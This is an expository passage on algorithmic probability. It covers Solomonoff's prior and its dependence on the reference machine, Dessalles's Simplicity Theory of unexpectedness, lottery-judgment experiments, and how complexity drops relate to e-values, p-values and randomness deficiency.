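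One reply is to accept that the choice of machine is subjective. Solomonoff listed subjectivity among the properties of his method in a 2009 abstract reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*. A forecaster who regards her choice of machine as part of her opinion doesn't need other people to converge on the same predictions. This avoids the dilemma, but it makes her price for the ninth digit as personal as any price in de Finetti's account.

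Solomonoff also called his theory "a kind of 'gold standard'", an ideal that real methods can approach as computers improve. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method, even one that always gives probability 1/2, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Every approximation with a fixed time limit also lacks the guaranteed convergence that made the exact prior seem ideal.

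A third reply is that the troublesome sequences are very unusual. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a forecaster can compete with every short, fast program by halving a program's share of the computing time for each extra digit of its length. An opponent would need computing time that grows faster than any computable function to construct a sequence that defeats the exact prior. But they acknowledge that producing a sequence that defeats a computable method takes only about as long as computing the method's own predictions, so this reply is weaker for the approximations people can actually use.

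Neth's argument refutes the claim that approximations inherit the guarantee for all computable sources. It matters less for a particular source that both forecasters have included. If both approximations give the alternating program a positive weight and enough time to run, both will converge on the right predictions as long as the digits keep alternating. But the forecasters then have to decide which programs to include, so they face the problem of listing hypotheses again.

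### Averaging over machines

Technical papers often fix one reference machine without specifying which, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) does. Some recent work tries to make the choice less arbitrary, partly out of interest in why neural networks predict well.

The forecaster could average over the machines. If she gives machines A and B equal weight and ignores the silent program, the programs that print 0 next and those that print 1 have total weights in the ratio 33 to 18, so the probability of 0 is 11/17, or about 0.65. This is above 1/2 because the observed digits are twice as probable under machine A as under machine B, which raises A's share of the weight from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had started with a weight of 0.9 on A, the probability of 0 would have been 0.89.

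Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages the versions of Solomonoff's prior given by all universal machines. He proves that every such average is itself a version of the prior, and that every version is such an average. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights, but doesn't rule out any of the original priors.

Young's method helps more when the forecaster has seen several sequences from the same source. He draws on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable observations, treating the sequences as separate draws and using each to update the weights on the machines. If earlier sequences usually kept alternating, machine A would gain weight before she saw 01010101. The starting weights would matter less as she saw more sequences, but she would still have to choose them.

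### Starting from what the observer knows

Ebtekar and colleagues instead give the machine a second input tape that programs can consult, containing everything the forecaster already has access to. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with access to the play can retrieve it with a short instruction. They argue that a prior should favour methods that are accessible in this way, and that there is no need to decide which methods are simple in an absolute sense.

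Suppose the tape contains records of earlier sequences in which four 01 pairs were always followed by 1s. A short program could copy this pattern from the records, which would give the forecaster a reason to use a machine like B. Without them, she would have no reason to build in the instruction that made the switching program short.

They prove that a rival can achieve a much lower total loss than she does only if the rival's program contains information about the data that her tape lacks, and that a short program is very unlikely to create such information from what is on the tape, even with random digits. This guarantees that no method she could realistically have used would have done much better, though she may still predict badly.

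The guarantee holds up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. If the ninth digit is 1, the forecaster with machine A, who gave it a probability of 1/17, loses about 4.1 bits, while a rival who was certain of a 1 loses nothing. A constant of 5 bits would allow this difference even if the rival knew nothing special about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that people can agree on a reference machine that keeps the constants small, and that each person's tape can supply any other languages they use. This answer is reasonable for thousands of digits, but a small constant can still determine the price of a single ticket.

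The guarantee also applies only to this way of measuring loss. If the forecaster has to guess each digit outright, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which all her guesses are wrong, although at least one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time.

Even with an agreed reference machine, she has to decide whether to treat old observations as the beginning of the sequence or as background information on the tape. If she treats a run of 0s as the beginning of the sequence, the probability that the next digit is 1 approaches 0 as the run gets longer. If she puts the run on the tape and starts a new sequence with the next digit, that probability stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is. Ebtekar and colleagues show that treating the data as one sequence is better for keeping the total loss low, while starting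 afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new sequence.

They describe the result as a subjective interpretation of probability, because people with different information will have different priors. But if two people agree on a reference machine and record the same information in the same way, the theory gives them the same price for a bet on the ninth digit. De Finetti rejected this kind of rule.

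## Judging the lottery draw 1-2-3-4-5-6 by its description

A machine that draws six numbers from 1 to 49 can produce 13,983,816 combinations, all equally probable if the lottery is fair. Most people still feel that 1-2-3-4-5-6 is far less likely to come up than 17-19-24-35-38-43. Solomonoff's prior gives 1-2-3-4-5-6 the higher probability, because a short program can produce it by counting from 1 to 6, but a program for the second draw has to list the numbers.

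Dessalles encountered this conflict in 2006, when he tried to use Solomonoff's formula to model human judgment. He replaced program length with an estimate of how complex a number looks to a person, and the formula made 33333 more probable than 28561. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had observed in 1972 that sequences with long verbal descriptions look random to people. Dessalles concluded that Solomonoff's formula gives the chance that a simple device will produce a number, whereas people think of lottery numbers as coming from a random device, which rarely produces simple ones.

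A forecaster could use a long record of past draws to correct Solomonoff's prior. By his convergence theorem, her probabilities would approach those of a fair machine. But she would then consider the two draws about equally probable, which doesn't match people's intuitions either.

### Two lengths and their difference

Dessalles calls his alternative Simplicity Theory. Dessalles (2008), in *SimplicityTheory*, compares two lengths, both measured in binary digits, or bits:

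- Generation complexity is the length of the shortest description of everything that must be settled for a situation to come about, given how the observer thinks the world works. If a visitor reaches you by chance after choosing among three roads at each of five junctions, it is 5 × log₂ 3, or 7.9 bits.
- Description complexity is the length of the shortest description the observer can find that singles the situation out. "A number" does not single out 131072, but "2 to the 17th power" does.

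The complexity drop, U, is the first length minus the second. Dessalles calls it unexpectedness and converts it into a probability:

p = 2^(−U).

Generating a five-digit number takes five choices among ten digits, or 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits. Describing 33333 takes only one choice of digit and an instruction to copy it. If we ignore the length of the instruction, the description takes 3.3 bits, so the drop is 13.3 bits and p is 1/10,000. This is the ordinary probability that five random digits are all the same, although the probability of 33333 itself is only 1/100,000. If the instruction took 4 bits, p would be 1/625. For most people, an irregular number such as 28561 has no description shorter than its own digits, so the drop is 0 and p is 1.

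The six coins that land in a straight, evenly spaced line have a much larger drop. Dessalles counts two coordinates for each coin, so generation takes 12 numbers. The description takes only four: two for the position of the first coin, one for the direction of the line and one for the spacing. If an observer can distinguish 64 values of each number, each takes 6 bits and the drop is 8 × 6 = 48 bits. That makes p about 3.6 × 10^(−15), the same as the chance of 48 tails in a row. If the coins were in line but unevenly spaced, the description would need five spacings instead of one, and the drop would be 24 bits.

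The 48 bits are an overestimate because they treat each coin as having its own place in the line. The observer would be just as struck by the coins in any of their 720 possible orders, so the drop is about 9.5 bits smaller and p is about 720 times as large.

Dessalles uses the formula to answer his question about who decides what is salient. A feature is relevant if it makes the description shorter. If the line is parallel to the edge of the table, the observer should notice this, because it makes the direction easier to describe. The observer can ignore a jumble of heads and tails because it doesn't shorten the description.

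Simple things are not always surprising in this theory. Trees in neat rows are easy to describe, but they are also easy to generate if somebody planted them according to a plan, so there is hardly any drop. The same rows on an island that has long been uninhabited would be very surprising. Even something certain to happen can have a large drop. A car's odometer is bound to show 33333 if the car lasts long enough, but children still get excited when it does.

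### What people do with lottery numbers

In his first test, Dessalles offered 26 people in a café a free ticket each for the French lottery. They had to choose two of 14 combinations, ten of which were the same for everyone. Nobody chose either of the two simplest, 1-2-3-4-5-6 and 34-35-36-37-38-39, and people typically said that playing them would be stupid or sure to fail. Dessalles calculated that 26 people choosing at random would all have avoided both combinations about three times in 10,000.

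Dessalles also wrote a small program to imitate how people spot patterns. It gave these two combinations lengths of 3 and 6 bits, compared with 26 for 14-24-36-38-42-44. By his formula, 1-2-3-4-5-6 is about 8 million times less probable than 14-24-36-38-42-44. But people's choices did not follow the lengths closely. Combinations with lengths of 9 to 12 bits were surprisingly popular, partly because some people looked for numbers with a personal meaning, such as a birthday or an area code. He considered the study far too small to give reliable results and called it no more than a hint.

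Lottery players do not always avoid simple runs. On 1 December 2020, the South African Powerball lottery drew 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 10 as the bonus number. The chance of this was about 1 in 42 million, and many people suspected fraud. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *The Whims of a Lottery*, 20 players had chosen those numbers, and they had to share the jackpot. If everyone had picked at random, 20 winners would have required about 850 million tickets on average, so this run was probably much more popular than most combinations. This counts against one answer Dessalles received when informally testing colleagues and engineering students, which was to choose 1-2-3-4-5-6 because nobody else would play it.

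Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability*, measured judgments more directly. They bought two randomly generated tickets for the Irish lottery, which draws six numbers from 45. They mixed each ticket with four decoys and asked 130 students to rank the five combinations by how likely each was to be the real one. They measured simplicity with a code for the gaps between successive numbers, in which a gap of 1 takes 2 bits and a gap of 9 or more usually takes 8. 1-2-3-4-5-6 takes 12 bits. The real tickets took 31 and 30 bits, close to the average for past draws, and the decoys took between 15 and 29.

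The students identified the real tickets 64 and 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) analyse the same experiment in more detail in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*. For the first ticket, the combinations that students ranked first averaged 28.2 bits in length, and those they ranked last averaged 18.4.

Maguire and colleagues contrast the students with someone who applies classical probability, considers all combinations equally likely and so can only guess. But someone using Bayes' theorem could do better. A fair lottery is as likely to produce a given patterned combination as any other, but a person making up decoys may be much more likely than the lottery to produce it. The students may therefore have used patterns to judge where a combination came from, without believing that a fair lottery is any less likely to produce a combination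 because it has a pattern.

In *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments* (2015), Saillenfest and Dessalles looked for a case where probability theory would be less useful. In their first story, a writer accuses a man of publishing her manuscript as his own, and says she hid her name in it. All the students they asked thought her case would be stronger if her name was Schildget than if it was Sami. They also thought it would be stronger if the first letters of the chapters spelled the name than if the reader had to alternate between first and second letters. According to Saillenfest and Dessalles, the complexity drop is at least the length of the name minus the length of the rule for finding it.

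Counting alternatives can explain these answers too. There are about 12 million times as many nine-letter strings as four-letter ones, so a given nine-letter name is much less likely to appear by chance. A writer who allows herself complicated rules has many more chances to find her name somewhere in the book.

In the main experiment, 352 people (the paper's counts by gender add up to 382) read a different story online, about a copied passage, and judged which details made plagiarism more likely. As predicted, they were more suspicious if the passage was longer, if it appeared in one piece, if the books were shorter, and if the passage came near the start of the accused man's book. Its position in the accuser's book was also predicted to matter, but made no significant difference. Saillenfest and Dessalles stress the effect of position because a probability model that treats all pages alike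 would not predict it. However, people may have ideas about where plagiarists put stolen passages. The experiment also tested only the direction of each effect, not whether 2^(−U) is the right number.

*Are random events perceived as rare?* (2020) reports six experiments in which people considered improbable outcomes of chance processes more random than probable ones. In Dessalles's examples, by contrast, an outcome seems improbable because it looks too regular to be random. People may be making different judgments when they call these two kinds of outcome "improbable."

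### Counting alternatives in generation complexity

In Dessalles's model, generation complexity often comes from counting the alternatives, although he wrote that the model lets people assign a probability without considering them. *The Fish story effect (atypicality)* (Dessalles, 2008) sets the generation complexity of an object in a class of N members at log₂ N. The French lottery's 13,983,816 combinations give 23.7 bits, and the 243 routes through five junctions give 7.9. Every member of the class gets the same generation complexity, so this rule is the principle of indifference expressed in logarithms.

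Dessalles (2008), in *Rare objects must be simple to be unexpected*, applies the method to the Inverted Jenny, an American airmail stamp of 1918 with its aeroplane printed upside down. Let N₀ be the number of stamps in the class, N_f the number that are inverted, and C(f) the number of bits needed to describe the feature "inverted". Generation takes log₂ N₀ bits. To describe one inverted stamp, an observer can name the feature and then pick out one of the stamps that have it, which takes C(f) + log₂ N_f bits. This gives

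p = (N_f/N₀) × 2^(C(f)).

Dessalles points out that the first factor is Laplace's classical probability. If 100 stamps in a million were inverted and describing that feature took 5 bits, p would be 1/10,000 × 2⁵, or 0.0032. The formula therefore corrects Laplace's ratio for the length of the feature's description.

For the coins, the observer needs a list of positions, so someone has to decide how finely to divide the floor, as Keynes had to do with a line. If the floor were divided more finely, with 128 distinguishable values for each number instead of 64, the drop would be 56 bits and p would be 256 times smaller.

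Sometimes the observer replaces the count with a causal story, such as how a printer came to put a sheet in upside down. An expert who knows how often this happened would get the same answer from the story as from counting. Dessalles accepts that a layperson, who might think such errors are common or find them hard to believe, would get a different answer. No list of alternatives is needed in that case, but the theory does not determine how many bits the story should take.

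The observer doesn't need to list in advance the features that would have been remarkable, such as "all the same digit" or "six numbers in a row", because any feature counts if it shortens the description. For the page on which six paragraphs begin with C, the description is shorter by five choices among 26 letters, or 23.5 bits, if copying the letter adds no bits. The formula then gives p = 1 in 12 million, which is one of the figures that the reader could have defended, but it still depends on counting the letters of the alphabet.

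### Selling tickets at these values

Suppose that before a draw, someone uses 2^(−U) as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if its combination is drawn. Neither 17-19-24-35-38-43 nor 6-17-21-28-37-42 has an obvious pattern, so each has a drop of about 0 and a price of about 1. An opponent sells this person both tickets for a total of about 2. At most one ticket can pay, so the person loses at least about 1 whatever the machine draws. A fair price for the pair would be about 1/7,000,000.

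The values can also be incoherent when one statement implies another. In an example from Saillenfest and Dessalles, people hear that Paul, a former Green activist, now drives a big SUV. They find this less probable than his driving a big SUV that runs on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which people regard as less polluting than petrol. The formula produces the same ranking, because LPG makes Paul's choice easier to explain and the situation longer to describe. But if Paul drives a big SUV that runs on LPG, he drives a big SUV, so an opponent could sell the bettor a ticket on the LPG SUV at the higher price, buy one from the bettor on any big SUV at the lower price, and be sure of a profit.

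Dessalles anticipated part of this problem. In a footnote to the 2006 paper, he wrote that it is generally difficult to verify that his values satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, because the events overlap. The value 1 applies to the event of getting five unrelated digits, which he took to include more particular events such as 33333. On this reading, 1 is a sensible price for a ticket on "some five-digit number", but the formula gives no price for a ticket on 28561.

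He later answers that the values apply after the event. On his website, he agrees that they add up to more than 1 but says this is not a problem, because only probabilities assigned beforehand have to add up to 1. Two unremarkable lottery draws can therefore both have a value close to 1. Saillenfest and Dessalles likewise say that the value is "not itself a probability measure". For an ideal judgment before the event, they use generation complexity alone and set description complexity to 0, because the question already specifies the situation. Every draw then has the same value, 2^(−23.7), or 1 in 13,983,816.

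This reply avoids the Dutch book, because nobody sells tickets on a draw that everyone has seen. But it also weakens the contrast with the betting accounts, because the number that can serve as a price now comes from counting the combinations and doesn't depend on the description of the draw.

Sileno and Dessalles suggest that 2^(−U) corresponds to the posterior probability of the observer's model of how the outcome came about. A value near 1 would then mean that the draw gives no reason to doubt the lottery, which could be true of any number of draws. But a description can be longer than the generation complexity, which makes U negative and the value greater than 1. In the code for the Irish lottery, an average draw takes 31 bits, although 23 are enough to pick out one of its 8,145,060 combinations, so the "posterior" would be about 256. Sileno and Dessalles regard such descriptions as inappropriate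 and require U to be at least 0. The theoretical basis for U is still unsettled, and *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) offers three possible justifications.

### How rare a large drop is

The complexity drop has a precise meaning under two assumptions. The first is that the observer has a probability P(x) for each possible outcome x and sets the generation complexity at −log₂ P(x). The second is that the descriptions form a prefix code. If L(x) is the length of the description of x, then U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L(x), and so

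2^(U(x)) = 2^(−L(x))/P(x).

To find the average of this quantity when P is correct, we multiply each value by P(x) and add the results. P(x) cancels out, leaving the sum of 2^(−L(x)), which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 cannot reach 1,000 more than once in 1,000 times, because those occasions alone would push the average above 1. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. In general,

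the probability under P that U is at least u is at most 2^(−u).

A drop of 20 bits or more therefore has a chance of at most about one in a million. If the observed drop is U bits, the chance of a drop at least that large is at most 2^(−U). This limit is not the probability of the outcome itself.

Mathematicians call this kind of drop the randomness deficiency of x. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines it with Kolmogorov complexity as the description length, and *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes* (2008) gives a limit of the same form for sequences. Maguire and colleagues use randomness deficiency as their measure of surprise. They let the description refer to P, so the observer can always use a code based on the probabilities, which keeps the deficiency from falling much below 0.

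The limit can be much higher than the observed frequency. In 624 Irish lottery draws over six years, the simplest combination took 20 bits to describe, a drop of about 3 bits. The formula allows a drop of that size in up to one draw in eight.

Dessalles deliberately does not use prefix codes, because he thinks of the end of a description as marked in some other way. This choice matters much more for betting than for how rare a large drop is in a fair lottery. The rarity changes little because there are fewer than 2^(m+1) descriptions of at most m bits, so the chance of a drop of at least u is still less than 2 × 2^(−u).

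### A bettor who stakes by a code

Suppose a bettor has 1 euro and can bet on the Irish lottery at fair odds, so that a stake on the right combination pays 8,145,060 times its amount. The bettor stakes 2^(−L(x)) euros on each combination x, where L(x) is the length in bits of x's description in Maguire and colleagues' code. If 1-2-3-4-5-6 comes up, the 1/4096 of a euro staked on it pays about 1,989 euros. An average draw, which takes 31 bits to describe, pays less than half a cent.

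In both cases, the payment is 2^U euros. The bettor can afford all these stakes because the code is a prefix code. The bettor keeps the money that would have gone on codewords for sequences that run past 45. Without the prefix rule, the bettor could number the combinations with the shortest available strings of 0s and 1s, but the stakes would then add up to about 23 euros.

The opponent sells tickets at prices P(x), and the bettor divides the euro according to a second set of prices, 2^(−L(x)). The value 2^(−U) is the first price divided by the second. Such ratios need not add up to 1, so there is no reason to expect them to work as prices.

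Statisticians now use such bets to test hypotheses. Glenn Shafer has proposed that researchers report the strength of their evidence as the factor by which a bet against a hypothesis multiplied the bettor's money. This factor is called an e-value if it is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. With a prefix code, 2^U meets both conditions. Grünwald and colleagues have developed tests based on such bets that remain valid when researchers decide to collect more data after seeing the first results.

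The more familiar p-value measures evidence on a different scale. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1 in 100. *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness* (2019) explains that dividing 1 by any e-value gives a p-value, so the 1,989 euros become a p-value of about 0.0005. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) traces e-values in the theory of randomness back to Levin, the mathematician who had made Solomonoff's theory rigorous.

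The two scales also correspond to the two kinds of description. According to *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives* (2023), randomness deficiency as Kolmogorov defined it, without a prefix code, matches a p-value, and the version with a prefix code matches an e-value. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (Vovk, 2026) compares these and related versions. Dessalles's descriptions don't use a prefix code, so his formula is closer to a p-value than to the result of a bet.

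A large e-value does not show that the lottery is probably rigged, because that also depends on what a person believed before the draw. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in a million that the Irish numbers come from some other source, which produces each combination with a probability of about 2^(−L(x)). If 1-2-3-4-5-6 comes up, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on this source by 1,989, to about 1 in 500. Maguire and colleagues begin with an imaginary news report of the same draw three weeks in a row, which would bring the odds to nearly 8,000 to 1 in favour of the other source.

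Maguire and colleagues claim that, according to classical probability theory, no series of results would ever lead us to revise our beliefs about such a device. This is true only of someone who was certain from the start that the device was fair. Anyone less certain can revise their beliefs, but they have to give the alternative a prior probability and say how it would produce the draws, as the physicist did with her theories of Mercury's orbit.

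### Fixing the code before the draw

The limit on large drops holds only if the observer chooses the code before the draw, just as the guesser had to choose his before hearing his friend's number. If the observer gave 17-19-24-35-38-43 a one-bit codeword after seeing it drawn, the drop would be 22.7 bits, and an ordinary draw would look like a 1-in-7-million surprise. A bettor using that code would be betting half their money on the winning combination after seeing the result.

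The same restriction applies to Kolmogorov's principle about events of very small probability, which *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) calls Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician. A fixed code meets the restriction without anyone naming a pattern, because "The drop will be at least 20 bits" is a single event that covers every draw whose codeword is short enough.

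Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, reach the same expression by counting the other events that might have attracted attention. If any of k equally improbable events would have seemed remarkable, statisticians multiply the probability of the one that happened by k, which they call a Bonferroni correction. An event A with a complexity of C(A) bits is one of about 2^(C(A)) events that are at least as simple. This gives

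2^(C(A)) × P(A),

which equals 2^(−U) if the generation complexity is −log₂ P(A). Bauwens and colleagues call it an effective p-value. An event with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a probability of 2^(−2000) is therefore stronger evidence than one with a complexity of 100 bits and a probability of 2^(−1000), because the corrected values are 2^(−1000) and 2^(−900). Dessalles's observer does not have to list the patterns that would have been remarkable, but the formula still makes an allowance for how many there are.

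Dessalles advises choosing the feature and the class of alternatives that make the drop as large as possible. This is legitimate if the language already had words for them and the description includes the bits needed to specify them. For example, Dessalles thinks 28561 would seem very peculiar to the few people who noticed that it is 13 to the fourth power. In the Elias gamma code, 13 takes 7 bits and 4 takes 5. If the instruction to raise a number to a power takes another 4, the description is 16 bits long, compared with 16.6 bits for choosing five digits. The drop is only 0.6 bits, so the discovery is hardly surprising.

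A prediction can make an ordinary draw remarkable. If somebody sealed 17-19-24-35-38-43 in an envelope and those numbers were then drawn, "the combination in the envelope" would be a very short description of the draw. Bauwens and colleagues make this point about prophecies in general.

A lottery result can be remarkable because of who wins, whatever the numbers are. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, ask how one could argue in court that something was wrong when a man organises a state lottery and his wife wins the main prize. Her numbers might have no pattern, but "the organiser's wife" is a short description of the winner in a language that everyone spoke before the draw. Bauwens and colleagues doubt that a court could agree on an exact complexity for such a description, because changing the language can change the length by far more than a few bits.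 They mention that large language models might supply the lengths, but people would then have to agree on a model.

A code can also lack a short description for a pattern that people notice. In 2009, the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row, and the authorities set up a commission to investigate. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) points out that a repeated number has to be generated twice but described only once. Maguire and colleagues' code describes each draw separately, so a bettor using it would gain nothing from the repetition.

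People's habits of noticing patterns existed before the draw, but nobody has written them down as a code. Dessalles's program looks only for steps of 1 and 2, whereas most people also see at once that 2-14-29-35-35-29-14-2 reads the same backwards. Adding a rule for symmetry after seeing this sequence could make the drop larger, but the limit of 2^(−u) would no longer apply to it.
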